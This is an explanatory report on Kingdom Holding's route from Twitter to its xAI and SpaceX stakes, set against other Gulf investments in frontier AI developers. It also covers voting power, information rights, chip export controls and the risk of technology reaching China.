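# Kingdom Holding's xAI stake and the debate over Gulf capital in frontier AI

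## What does Kingdom Holding own, and is it state money?

Kingdom Holding Company is a Riyadh investment firm listed on the Saudi stock exchange. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, a member of the Saudi royal family, founded it in 1980 and chairs it. Its interests include Four Seasons hotels and petrochemicals, but its best-known asset today is its stake in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. Kingdom Holding owns 42.4 million SpaceX Class A shares, which trade on Nasdaq. In June 2026, it said these shares made up 0.34% of SpaceX. Nair (2026), in *SpaceX surge further boosts Saudi billionaire prince's fortune*, attributes about 0.29% more to the prince personally. Both are small minority stakes, without enough votes to control SpaceX on their own.

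The holding is relevant to AI because SpaceX owns xAI, which Musk founded in 2023. SpaceX has since renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence, but this report calls it xAI. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. xAI is one of them because it trains its own general-purpose models, the Grok family, and runs some of the world's largest AI data centres to do it.

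Kingdom Holding bought shares in Twitter and later in xAI, and a buyout and two mergers turned them into its current SpaceX stake.

### From Twitter to SpaceX

Kingdom Holding put $50 million into Twitter in 2011, before the social network went public, and another $50 million in 2015, according to the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah's *From Twitter to SpaceX* (2026). Some accounts date the investment to 2011 and others to 2015, and both are right. Prince Alwaleed also bought shares on his own account, on a much larger scale. In a joint statement of October 2015, *Prince Alwaleed & KHC Increase their Investment in Twitter*, he and the company reported owning 34,948,975 shares between them, a little over 5% of Twitter and worth $1 billion. The prince held 30,100,078 of those and the company 4,848,897. Headlines have often credited the whole block to Kingdom Holding, which owned about 14%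 of it.

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 for $44 billion, or $54.20 a share. Instead of taking cash, the prince and his company exchanged their public shares for shares in the private company that now owned Twitter. Musk had listed the prince's commitment of all 34.9 million shares months earlier in an *SC 13D/A*, a disclosure form filed with the US securities regulator, the SEC. The shares were worth $1.89 billion at Musk's price, which made the prince and Kingdom Holding jointly the second-largest investor after Musk, as Arab News reported in *Saudi Kingdom Holding Co. rolls over ownership of $1.89bn Twitter shares* (2022). The stake prompted calls in Washington for a security review. Kingdom Holding's own shares were worth 986 million riyals, about $263 million, according to Argaam's *Kingdom Holding rolls over 4.85 mln shares in Twitter* (2022).

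In 2024, Kingdom Holding invested $400 million in xAI's Series B funding round and another $400 million in its Series C round that December. Kingdom Holding Company (2024) gave xAI's valuation as $25 billion in the earlier round and $45 billion in the later one. The announcement is loosely worded, giving a "total investment value" of $800 million and then describing growth in xAI's valuation, so a reader could read part of that sum as a paper gain. Al-Eqtisadiah treats all $800 million as money paid in, which brings the company's total outlay since 2011 to $900 million.

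In March 2025 xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, and paid entirely in shares. The parties valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt, so X's owners received 33/113 of the merged company, or about 29%. A 1% stake in X became a 0.29% stake in the larger company. SpaceX bought xAI the same way on 2 February 2026, valuing itself at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, which gave xAI's owners a fifth of the enlarged SpaceX.

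These ratios allow a rough estimate of where the SpaceX shares came from. Excluding the debt in Musk's buyout, Twitter's equity in 2022 was worth roughly $32 billion, so the company's $263 million was about 0.8% of it and the prince's $1.63 billion about 5%. Multiplying each share by 29% and then by a fifth shows that the company's old Twitter shares account for only about 0.05% of SpaceX, while the prince's account for about 0.29%, close to his entire reported holding. The calculation leaves out the shares that xAI sold to other investors along the way, so the second decimal place is unreliable, but the difference is large enough that the conclusion still holds. Roughly six-sevenths of Kingdom Holding's SpaceX stake comes from its 2024 investment in xAI, while the prince's personal stake comes mostly from his Twitter investment.

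SpaceX listed on Nasdaq on 12 June 2026, raising $75 billion at $135 a share in the largest public offering to date. The listing gave Kingdom Holding's SpaceX shares a market price but did not change their number. Its percentage stake has fallen because SpaceX issued new shares in the offering and again in August, when it bought the coding-software company Cursor with stock. Investing.com's market data page *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX)* lists 13.58 billion shares now outstanding, so Kingdom Holding's 42.4 million shares are 0.31% of the total.

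### What the stake is worth, and whether any of it has been sold

Kingdom Holding carried the stake in its accounts at $4.47 billion on 31 March 2026, about ten weeks before the listing. After the first day's trading, it told the Saudi exchange that the same shares were worth $6.83 billion, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *Kingdom Holding: our SpaceX stake is worth $6.83 billion* (2026). The share price has changed a lot since then.

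| Date in 2026 | SpaceX share price | Value of the 42.4 million shares | Multiple of $900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March (book value) | about $105, implied | $4.47 billion | 5.0 |
| 12 June, offer price | $135.00 | $5.73 billion | 6.4 |
| 12 June, close | $160.95 | $6.83 billion | 7.6 |
| 16 June, record close | $211.39 | $8.97 billion | 10.0 |
| August, first release of locked shares | $114.92 | $4.87 billion | 5.4 |
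| 4 December, close | $132.01 | $5.60 billion | 6.2 |

The investment is worth a little over six times its cost, with the shares just under their offer price. That multiple is somewhat generous because it counts the Twitter shares at their original cost of $100 million, though Kingdom Holding could have taken $263 million in cash for them in 2022. Counting them at $263 million raises the amount at stake to about $1.06 billion and lowers the multiple to 5.3.

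As far as anyone has disclosed, none of this gain is cash yet. Kingdom Holding classifies the shares as fair value through other comprehensive income, so changes in their price affect shareholders' equity but not profit. Its net profit for the third quarter of 2026 fell 61.7%, to 304 million riyals (about $81 million). Al-Eqtisadiah's *Profits of Saudi Kingdom Holding plunge 62% in the third quarter* (2026) attributed the fall mainly to the absence of a one-off gain from the year before and to higher operating and financing costs. Any gain from selling SpaceX shares would also be left out of profit, so profit figures don't show whether the company has sold any.

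Kingdom Holding's shares rose about 78% between February and the SpaceX listing, then closed 6.4% lower on 14 June, the first Saudi trading day after it. Al-Eqtisadiah's *SpaceX rises and Kingdom Holding falls 6%* (2026) attributes the fall to traders asking when the company could turn its SpaceX gain into cash. By then, the SpaceX stake made up close to 35% of Kingdom Holding's assets at market value.

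Kingdom Holding was bound by a lock-up, the customary agreement that stops existing shareholders from selling straight after a listing. It ran for up to 180 days, with earlier release possible depending on SpaceX's results and share price. SpaceX freed its shareholders in stages, which advisers interviewed by Fortune (2026) explained as a way to keep billions of shares from reaching the market at once. More than 900 million shares became free to trade in August, according to KIRO 7's *SpaceX shares rise even as company insiders get a chance to sell* (2026). According to Carter's *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date* (2026), about 1.3 billion followed in October, and up to 797.6 million more are due on 8 December.

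Kingdom Holding may therefore have been able for some months to sell part of its stake, but no sale had been reported by early December 2026. In June the company called itself a long-term investor in SpaceX and classed the shares as a non-current asset, which is consistent with keeping them. The figure of 42.4 million also dates from June, so it would not reflect any later sale.

### Private or state capital?

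A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund owned by a state. Saudi Arabia's is the Public Investment Fund (PIF), which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs. Kingdom Holding is not a sovereign wealth fund. Prince Alwaleed owns 78.13% of it, PIF owns 16.87%, and other shareholders own the remaining 5%.

In a 2022 SEC filing, the prince still reported owning 95% of the company. He sold PIF its 16.87% only in May of that year, for about $1.5 billion. The purchase gave the Saudi state an indirect interest in everything Kingdom Holding owns, including about 0.06% of SpaceX (0.34% × 16.87%). That is roughly 7 million shares, worth some $940 million at the December price. PIF also held far more SpaceX shares directly, over 154 million at the end of June (Gad, 2026, *PIF holds $26.3bn stake in SpaceX as of end of June*). Humain, an AI company that PIF backs, had put $3 billion into xAI.

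About five-sixths of the stake is therefore privately owned. People who still call it state money are thinking mainly of November 2017, when the Saudi authorities detained Prince Alwaleed along with other princes, ministers and businessmen, many of them at the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. The government called this an anti-corruption campaign, and the committee running it answered to Mohammed bin Salman. The prince went home in late January 2018, after nearly three months. Saudi officials said he had agreed to a financial settlement. He maintained that he had done nothing wrong, and told an interviewer that March that he had reached a confidential understanding with the government. He kept control of Kingdom Holding. Neither side has published the terms, so outsiders do not know how much he paid, if anything, or whether he made any promise about later investments. No public document connects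 the settlement with the sale to PIF four years later.

Critics argue from this history that a royal's listed company cannot refuse its government. The state held the prince for months without a public trial, and he still lives under its jurisdiction. The man who oversaw the campaign also chairs PIF, the company's second-largest shareholder. If the government wanted Kingdom Holding to buy or keep a stake in a company, it could ask the prince directly, regardless of the size of PIF's shareholding.

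The opposing argument is that Kingdom Holding invests for profit and did so long before PIF bought a stake in it. The prince became known internationally for his bet on Citigroup in the 1990s, according to AGBI's *Saudi's Kingdom Holding to maintain $1.89bn Twitter stake* (2022). He bought into Twitter six years before his detention and eleven before PIF became a shareholder. When Kingdom Holding announced its second xAI purchase, it mentioned the close relationship between Musk and the prince but not national policy. BlackRock, Fidelity and Sequoia Capital backed the same funding round, so the purchase does not need a political explanation.

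The point about timing applies to the Twitter shares, and therefore to most of what the prince holds personally. It does not apply to the $800 million that went into xAI in 2024, seven years after his detention and two years after PIF became a shareholder in Kingdom Holding. Most of Kingdom Holding's SpaceX stake comes from that money. The good returns are also weak evidence of whether the prince acted independently. Saudi Arabia has made AI central to its plans for an economy less dependent on oil, so he might have bought xAI in 2024 whether he was following instructions or his own judgement.

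The Saudi government could put pressure on Kingdom Holding, but there is no documented case of it directing what the company did with its Twitter, xAI or SpaceX shares. On the available record, Kingdom Holding's money is best described as private capital with a state minority shareholder, controlled by a man whom the state has detained once and could pressure again. A decision that lost the company money and suited the government would be a reason to revise that description.

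## How do the other Gulf stakes in frontier AI compare?

Most Gulf money in frontier AI developers comes from state-owned or state-backed investors. The main ones are PIF and its AI company Humain in Saudi Arabia, MGX and G42 in Abu Dhabi, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA). MGX invests in AI and advanced technology, while G42 is an AI company that buys advanced chips and runs data centres.

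| Investor | Owners or backers | Holdings in frontier AI developers | Size | Aim besides a financial return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kingdom Holding | Prince Alwaleed 78.13%, PIF 16.87%, others 5% | SpaceX | 42.4 million shares, 0.31% | None documented |
| PIF | Saudi state | SpaceX | 154.15 million shares, about 1.1% | A Saudi economy less dependent on oil |
| Humain | PIF 51%, Saudi Aramco 49% | SpaceX, through $3 billion put into xAI | About 0.24% at the merger (estimate) | Saudi data centres, and AI services for export |
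| MGX | Founding partners Mubadala and G42; outside investors in its fund | OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX | Percentages not disclosed | Holdings at every stage of AI, from chips to models |
| QIA | Qatari state | Anthropic, and xAI before its merger with SpaceX | Not disclosed | A larger technology sector at home |
| G42 | Mubadala, Microsoft and others | No direct stake disclosed | None disclosed | Abu Dhabi as a centre for computing |

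### Saudi Arabia

PIF's stake appeared in its US filings after SpaceX listed. Large investors must send the SEC a quarterly list of their US-listed shares, called a 13F. PIF's list for the end of June 2026 included 154.15 million SpaceX Class A shares, according to CairoScene's *Saudi PIF Discloses $26.38 Billion Stake in SpaceX* (2026). PIF probably held most of this stake before the offering, although Gad described it as a new investment. Reuters had put PIF's stake at just under 1% when SpaceX was still private and its shares were not reported on 13Fs.

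PIF held 1.17% of SpaceX at the end of June. That figure uses the share counts in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which gives 5.70 billion Class B shares after the listing, and 7.46 billion Class A shares if the underwriters used their whole option to buy extra stock. SpaceX later announced that they had. The same holding is 1.14% of the 13.58 billion shares now outstanding. PIF has only about 0.24% of the votes, because each Class B share carries ten votes.

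By 30 September, PIF's SpaceX stake was worth $23.25 billion, about 80% of the US shares that PIF reported, according to Arab News' *SpaceX makes up 80% of Saudi sovereign wealth fund's US stock investments* (2026). SpaceX is less than 3% of PIF's total assets, which exceed $900 billion. The 80% figure is much higher because a 13F filing leaves out most of what PIF owns, and because the games company Electronic Arts had dropped off PIF's list during the quarter, which shrank the total. SpaceX made up close to 35% of Kingdom Holding's assets in June, so a fall in the share price would hurt Kingdom Holding far more than PIF.

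Humain acquired its stake separately. PIF launched the company in May 2025 and now shares ownership with Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reported that Aramco is paying about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing and digital assets, for its 49%. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI's $20 billion Series E round and announced in February 2026 that its xAI holding had become SpaceX shares. EnterpriseAM cites a Bloomberg estimate that these were 0.24% of the merged company, which would be about 30 million shares.

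Public sources don't show whether PIF's 154.15 million shares include Humain's 30 million. PIF's stake of just under 1% of SpaceX before the offering was at most 125 million shares, so its June figure is at least 29 million higher. Humain's shares would account for that difference almost exactly, but so would a purchase of about $3.9 billion in the offering. Eye of Riyadh's *PIF bids for shares in SpaceX's IPO* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that PIF had ordered between $1 billion and $5 billion of stock.

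A precedent suggests that PIF's June figure excludes Humain's shares. When PIF moved its stake in the games publisher Take-Two to a subsidiary, Savvy Games Group, the shares disappeared from PIF's own 13F, according to Arab News' *Saudi Public Investment Fund cuts US equity holdings to $12.9bn*. PIF and Humain together own about 1.4% of SpaceX if the June figure excludes Humain's shares, or 1.1% if it includes them.

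### Abu Dhabi and Qatar

PIF and Humain have disclosed investments in only one developer, while MGX has backed three competing ones. An Emirati government council created MGX in 2024, with G42 and the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala as founding partners, according to Mogielnicki's *The Emergent Gulf Sovereign Wealth Fund-Global Tech Nexus*. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reports that MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round and joined xAI's Series E. MGX also bought Anthropic shares in several private rounds and again when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026.

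MGX has not disclosed what percentage of Anthropic it owns, but its reported gain implies a minimum. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the stake had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the closing price of $97.17 on 19 November, the first day of trading. Jiemian's *Anthropic's record IPO gives Abu Dhabi's MGX a $20 billion paper gain* (2026) reported an offer price of $83, and *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) put Anthropic's valuation at roughly $1.5 trillion. If that valuation was at the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the close. MGX's stake was worth its cost plus the gain, so it was worth more than $20 billion, or more than 1.1% of Anthropic. MGX's Anthropic shares alone are therefore in the same range as PIF's SpaceX stake, which was worth about $20.3 billion at the December price.

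MGX closed its first fund with $49 billion in commitments. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reported that MGX raised money from outside investors, so some of the money it invests may not be Abu Dhabi's, though MGX still chooses the investments. It is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets across all the technology that AI requires, not just AI developers, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*.

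Less is public about QIA. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) reported that it invested in xAI's Series C round in December 2024 alongside Kingdom Holding and Oman's sovereign wealth fund. In May 2026 it added to an existing stake in Anthropic, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. Like Kingdom Holding, QIA bought into rounds that others led, but it invests for a government.

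Hussain Sajwani, chairman of the Dubai property company DAMAC, is another private Gulf investor in frontier AI. He bought Anthropic shares for $50 million in 2024 from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He now values them at $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*.

G42 helped found MGX but has no disclosed stake of its own in a frontier AI developer. Its importance to frontier AI comes from what it builds. It has closer ties to government than Kingdom Holding does. Mogielnicki, writing in 2024, named Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, as G42's chairman. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that year for a minority stake, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

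### Buying shares and building data centres

An investor who buys new shares in a developer gives it cash that it can spend anywhere. The investor can usually sell the shares once the company has listed. A data-centre builder provides land, electricity, buildings and often chips, then charges for their use. The builder cannot leave quickly, but the machines are in its own country, where local companies and ministries can use some of the capacity.

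G42 is developing a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. It includes Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster of AI computers. G42's partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, and Hancock puts the cost of the campus at around $30 billion. The first Nvidia chips arrived in May 2026, and the partners planned to have 200 megawatts running by the end of the year, a fifth of Stargate UAE's capacity and 4% of the campus's.

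Humain buys shares and also builds data centres. According to Bowden (2026), in *xAI Receives $3B Investment From Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN*, it plans 3 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, and its agreement with xAI provides for more than 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia, where the partners intend to deploy Grok. Humain made that agreement before it invested in xAI, so it did not need a stake to get the deal. The stake may still help Humain keep xAI as a customer.

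MGX also owns data centres, but some of its largest projects are outside the Gulf. MGX and its partners bought the operator Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expanding it. In France, MGX is planning up to 3 gigawatts of capacity with the state investment bank Bpifrance and the AI developer Mistral, which will get priority access. Blake (2026) reported in *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN* that Qai, a national AI company in Qatar, had announced a $20 billion infrastructure partnership with the investment firm Brookfield.

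Kingdom Holding has announced no comparable project, and its only known role in frontier AI is as a shareholder.

### Why developers take the money and states offer it

Developers need money mainly for computing power. SpaceX's capital spending reached $18 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed by $18B* (2026). That figure includes rockets and satellites, but AI had taken about three-quarters of the total in the previous quarter. SpaceX's prospectus included AI computing among the planned uses of the money from its listing. Anthropic planned to spend the $65 billion from its May 2026 Series H round on more computing capacity.

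The Gulf governments want income that does not depend on oil. Hancock reports that Saudi Arabia wants AI to contribute 12% of its economic output by the end of the decade, and that the UAE wants 40% by 2031. Gains on shares in AI companies can help, but Gulf funds have lost money on technology before. PIF and Mubadala were large investors in SoftBank's first Vision Fund, which backed WeWork, an office-rental company that later went bankrupt.

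Mogielnicki argued in 2024 that Gulf governments no longer seemed content with financial returns from technology and wanted their countries to become centres for it. PIF's governor, Yasir al-Rumayyan, had said that Saudi Arabia was well placed to host AI because it had plentiful energy and political will. These aims explain the data centres better than they explain the share purchases. Owning 1% of SpaceX gives PIF no right to computing power, whereas Aramco expects to use Humain's data centres in its industrial operations.

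### How much do developers depend on Gulf money?

The best-documented case is xAI's Series E. Humain's $3 billion was 15% of the $20 billion round, and MGX added an undisclosed amount, so the total Gulf share was above 15%. By comparison, Kingdom Holding's $400 million was about 7% of xAI's $6 billion Series C. Humain's $3 billion would have covered only about 15 days of SpaceX's capital spending at the second-quarter rate.

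Gulf investment in Anthropic's $65 billion Series H is harder to measure because neither MGX nor QIA has disclosed how much it invested. MGX's share was probably small, since its entire $49 billion fund would have covered three-quarters of the round, and it had already invested money from that fund in 14 companies.

A firmer estimate is possible for an earlier Anthropic round, which MGX co-led and which raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. Adjusted for the shares Anthropic issued later, each dollar invested in that round was worth roughly four dollars at the close on 19 November, a gain of three. MGX's gain on all its Anthropic shares was about $20 billion, so it cannot have invested much more than $7 billion in that round, or a little under a quarter of the total. It probably invested less, because part of the gain came from Anthropic shares it already owned.

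Anthropic also had plenty of other willing investors by the time it listed. It raised $81.3 billion in the offering and another $26 billion in a private placement. Investors ordered close to seven times the shares on offer, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Gulf News. Investors often order more than they expect to receive, so real demand was lower, but Anthropic could very likely have filled the offering without Gulf buyers.

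An investor's share of a round can understate its importance, because a large early commitment can persuade others to join. MGX co-led two of the rounds described here. Developers may also find Gulf shareholders easier to replace than Gulf data centres. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, values the region mainly for how much it can build and how quickly, calling it "an external accelerator" for the United States. If OpenAI comes to rely on Stargate UAE, it could not quickly find another gigawatt of data-centre capacity elsewhere. That reliance is still mostly in the future, since only 200 megawatts are due by the end of 2026.

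## Could Gulf investors gain influence or protected technology?

Shareholders can influence a company by voting, by sitting on its board, or by having money the company will want again. Some also see confidential information. Access to advanced chips is separate, because the US government decides who may import them. The evidence varies widely across these channels, and SpaceX's voting rules are the easiest to check.

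### Votes and board seats

Gulf investors hold SpaceX's Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. Musk has 82.3% of the votes. Kingdom Holding has 42.4 million of about 64.4 billion votes, or 0.07%, based on the share counts in SpaceX's prospectus. The Saudi total, including the prince's personal stake, PIF and Humain, is roughly 0.4%, assuming PIF's reported shares exclude Humain's.

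SpaceX's charter also protects Musk's position. Class B holders elect 51% of the directors on their own. All shareholders vote together on the rest, so Musk decides those seats too. Removing him as chief executive or chairman takes a majority of the Class B votes, and he holds more than 90% of them. A Gulf fund could not buy into this class, because Class B shares generally convert to Class A shares when sold, and SpaceX can issue new ones only to Musk, his family and certain entities that the charter permits.

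Kingdom Holding can't do much with the lesser rights of a shareholder either. To put a proposal to a meeting, an investor must have held at least $1 million of stock, or 3% of the voting shares, for six months. Kingdom Holding easily meets that requirement, but it must also canvass the holders of 67% of the votes. It can't reach that threshold without canvassing Musk, because all the other shareholders combined have less than 18%. Suing the directors on the company's behalf requires 3% of all shares, currently about 407 million, and the four Saudi holders together have about 260 million.

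The US Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) warned SpaceX shortly before the listing that buyers of Class A shares would have "little or no voice" in its governance. That fairly describes Kingdom Holding's voting power, but an investor can have more influence than its votes suggest. Funds run by Antonio Gracias's firm, Valor Equity Partners, hold about 503 million Class A shares, which carry less than 1% of the votes, yet Gracias sits on SpaceX's board. Valor is also an important supplier, leasing computing equipment to xAI subsidiaries under three contracts worth more than $20 billion in total.

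No Gulf investor has a comparable position. The prospectus lists no director from a Gulf fund. Humain comes closest, through its data-centre agreement with xAI.

### Information rights

Information rights are an investor's contractual rights to see nonpublic company information. In November 2022, The Washington Post reported that large investors in Musk's Twitter buyout had negotiated such rights in confidential agreements, with priority for those who put in $250 million or more. Its anonymous sources said the information covered Twitter's finances and potentially its users.

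The joint stake of the prince and Kingdom Holding was well above the threshold. The company's own part, about $263 million, would have been just above it. The Post's sources described what the agreements allowed, but did not say that any investor had received user data. The Post also noted that some agreements might contain exceptions for foreign investors.

It isn't publicly known whether those rights survived the later mergers with xAI and SpaceX. The prospectus describes one investors' rights agreement, from 2020, whose parties include Google and Valor. It lists rights related to registering shares for sale but doesn't mention access to confidential information.

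SpaceX's stock market listing reduces a large investor's information advantage. The company must now publish its accounts and other important information. A US rule called Regulation FD also restricts listed companies from sharing market-moving information with selected shareholders unless those shareholders agree to keep it confidential. Trading on such information is illegal, so an investor who wants to be free to sell has a reason not to receive it.

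Investors keep what they learned while the company was private even after it goes public, and Regulation FD does little to protect technical details that would not affect the share price. A business partner may need some of those details to do its work, which again makes Humain a more likely recipient than Kingdom Holding.

### The Saudi agents inside Twitter

In one proven case, the Saudi state obtained confidential information from Twitter, in which Kingdom Holding owned shares, through employees rather than shareholders. In 2019, US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, and a Saudi national, Ahmed Almutairi, with acting as illegal Saudi agents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*.

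Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. Trial evidence showed that a Saudi official gave him a watch in London in December 2014, and that he then began looking up private information about accounts, including one belonging to a prominent critic of the royal family. He later offered the watch for sale at $42,000. The official also sent two payments of $100,000. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*, the official ran the private office of a royal who became defence minister and deputy crown prince. Mohammed bin Salman, who now chairs PIF, held those posts.

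A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022. In June 2026, the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for falsifying a document because prosecutors had tried him in California for something he did in Seattle. The ruling left his foreign-agent and fraud convictions in place (Raymond, 2026, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*). A co-defendant whom the trial judge considered more culpable had fled to Saudi Arabia.

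Critics of Gulf investment often cite the case, which shows that Saudi officials wanted private data and were willing to break US law to get it. But it is poor evidence that shareholdings provide such data. Kingdom Holding and the prince already owned Twitter shares, yet the official still paid an employee $242,000 in cash and gifts. For an AI developer, the closest parallel would be a foreign government bribing an engineer, which doesn't require owning shares in the company.

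### Dependence on future money

An investor may have influence because a company hopes to raise more money from it later. Anthropic is the best-documented example, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to his staff about the problem.

In March 2024, the bankrupt exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds but did not plan to object to other sovereign investors, including Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. A Mubadala company then bought about $500 million of the shares. The sale did little to make Anthropic dependent on Gulf capital, because the proceeds went to FTX's creditors.

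In July 2025, Wired published a leaked memo in which Amodei told Anthropic staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without some of it. He accepted that the investment would probably enrich dictators.

Amodei also explained that a fund could have leverage over a company even without votes or demands, because the company has a reason not to upset a fund that might invest in its next round. He worried that the largest sums might come with conditions, so he planned to find out how much Anthropic could raise without any, and to hold firm if investors asked for them.

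Amodei defended the change by distinguishing investment from infrastructure. He had opposed building large AI training clusters in the Gulf, arguing that authoritarian governments could use them for military advantage or to pressure democracies. He saw no contradiction in taking money from a purely financial investor, which would not get that hardware. QIA joined an Anthropic funding round that September, and MGX co-led another in early 2026.

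In May 2026, Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI and describing how the Chinese government uses the technology to censor and repress. In the Intercept article *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) accused the company of a double standard, pointing out that its paper did not mention the stake in Anthropic held by Abu Dhabi, an authoritarian monarchy.

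The criticism is reasonable given Anthropic's public language, which condemned authoritarian governments in general and not only China's. It is weaker as evidence of investor influence. The leverage Amodei described could produce this kind of silence, but a paper about competition with China might have left out Abu Dhabi anyway. It would be a clearer sign of influence if Anthropic dropped its objections to Gulf training clusters after taking Gulf money, especially if MGX or QIA had asked it to. There is no public evidence that either fund has made such a request.

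Anthropic is also better able to refuse one now than it was when Amodei wrote the memo, because so many other investors wanted shares in its November listing.

### Political ties and the Trump family

Gulf investors may also seek influence with the US government, which controls chip exports. Four days before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, an investment vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, reportedly agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial. Of that money, $187 million went to Trump family entities. Two of the five board seats went to executives who also held positions at Sheikh Tahnoun's company G42.

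Those details come from press reports that Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim (2026), two Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, cited in a letter to the Treasury secretary. Four months after the reported agreement, the Trump administration announced a partnership that opened the way for large chip sales to the UAE. The senators did not claim that the investment helped to secure the chips. Their letter concerned customers' personal data, possible special treatment for the investors and whether CFIUS had reviewed the purchase. They mentioned AI chips only to note that G42's involvement had been a sticking point in the review of another transaction.

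The conflict of interest is serious even without proof of a bargain. A foreign official whose company wanted US chips reportedly invested in the president's family business, and the president's administration would decide whether to approve the chip sales. The administration also wanted Gulf investment in the United States and more foreign customers for American technology, so it had other reasons to approve them. Records of how officials made the chip decisions would be much better evidence of a bargain than the order of events. None of this involved the Gulf stakes in AI developers, and no similar arrangement involving Kingdom Holding is publicly known.

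### Chips and model weights

Owning shares in SpaceX or Anthropic doesn't give an investor a right to advanced chips or access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. If PIF doubled its SpaceX stake, Humain's chip suppliers would still need US export licences.

The United States began restricting AI chip sales to China in 2022. In October 2023, it extended the licence requirement to much of the Middle East, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, partly out of concern that Chinese buyers would obtain chips through other countries. In January 2025, the Biden administration proposed worldwide limits that would also have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

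The US government announced its Gulf partnerships in the same week. The preliminary agreement with the UAE reportedly allowed for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. Humain was to receive 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at first and several hundred thousand over the following years. These sales were only planned and still needed licences.

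In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. G42's limit is about a third of the 100,000 chips a year in the earlier plan.

If xAI runs Grok on Humain's machines in Saudi Arabia, as the partners intend, it will have to put a copy of the model's weights there. Someone with access to the building or the network could try to steal them. Encrypting the weights, limiting staff access and hiring outsiders to test the defences would reduce that risk. xAI can insist on all of these measures in its contract, whether or not Humain owns any SpaceX shares.

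### Could the technology reach China?

The main security argument against the chip sales is that China could benefit from them. A middleman could smuggle chips out of the Gulf, or a Gulf data centre could rent computing power to a Chinese company without moving any hardware.

G42's history gives this argument some weight. Warren and Kim wrote that US intelligence had long warned that G42 may have provided technology that helped China's military. They also cited reports that its current chief executive had worked with Chinese engineers on a messaging app that was really a surveillance tool. G42 has since said that it sold its investments in Chinese companies, and it agreed to remove Chinese equipment when it sought closer ties with Microsoft. But the investments went to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees, so he is still connected to those companies.

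Other Gulf companies still do business with both American and Chinese technology companies. The Emirati telecoms company e& has worked with Microsoft and Huawei. In Saudi Arabia, Huawei opened a cloud data centre in 2023 and announced a $400 million investment in its cloud business. Such ties could make it easier for protected technology to leak, but they do not show that any has. The chips for the Abu Dhabi campus have been there for only about seven months, which is too short a time to judge how well the safeguards work.

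Supporters of the partnerships reply that refusing them would help China more. The Gulf states intend to build data centres either way, and if American companies could not supply them, Huawei and other Chinese companies would try to. Washington would also lose the fast construction that Soliman values in the region. Gulf governments that relied on American chips would need new licences each time they wanted newer hardware, which would give Washington leverage over them.

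How convincing this is depends on whether Chinese companies could supply enough good chips to replace Nvidia's. Washington's hold over Gulf governments is also limited, because it can refuse future shipments but would struggle to recover chips already installed in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh.

Some supporters therefore want strict conditions on the sales. A proposal from the Republican senator Tom Cotton would require exported chips to have a feature that verifies their location, which would help detect smuggling. This would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips remotely, so data-centre operators would also have to identify customers who use large amounts of computing power, and independent auditors would have to check their records. Audits could also reveal whether Gulf governments were using the chips to expand their own surveillance, such as Abu Dhabi's Falcon Eye camera network. Another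 proposal would create a special inspector general who could demand documents from contractors and investigate conflicts of interest like the World Liberty investment.

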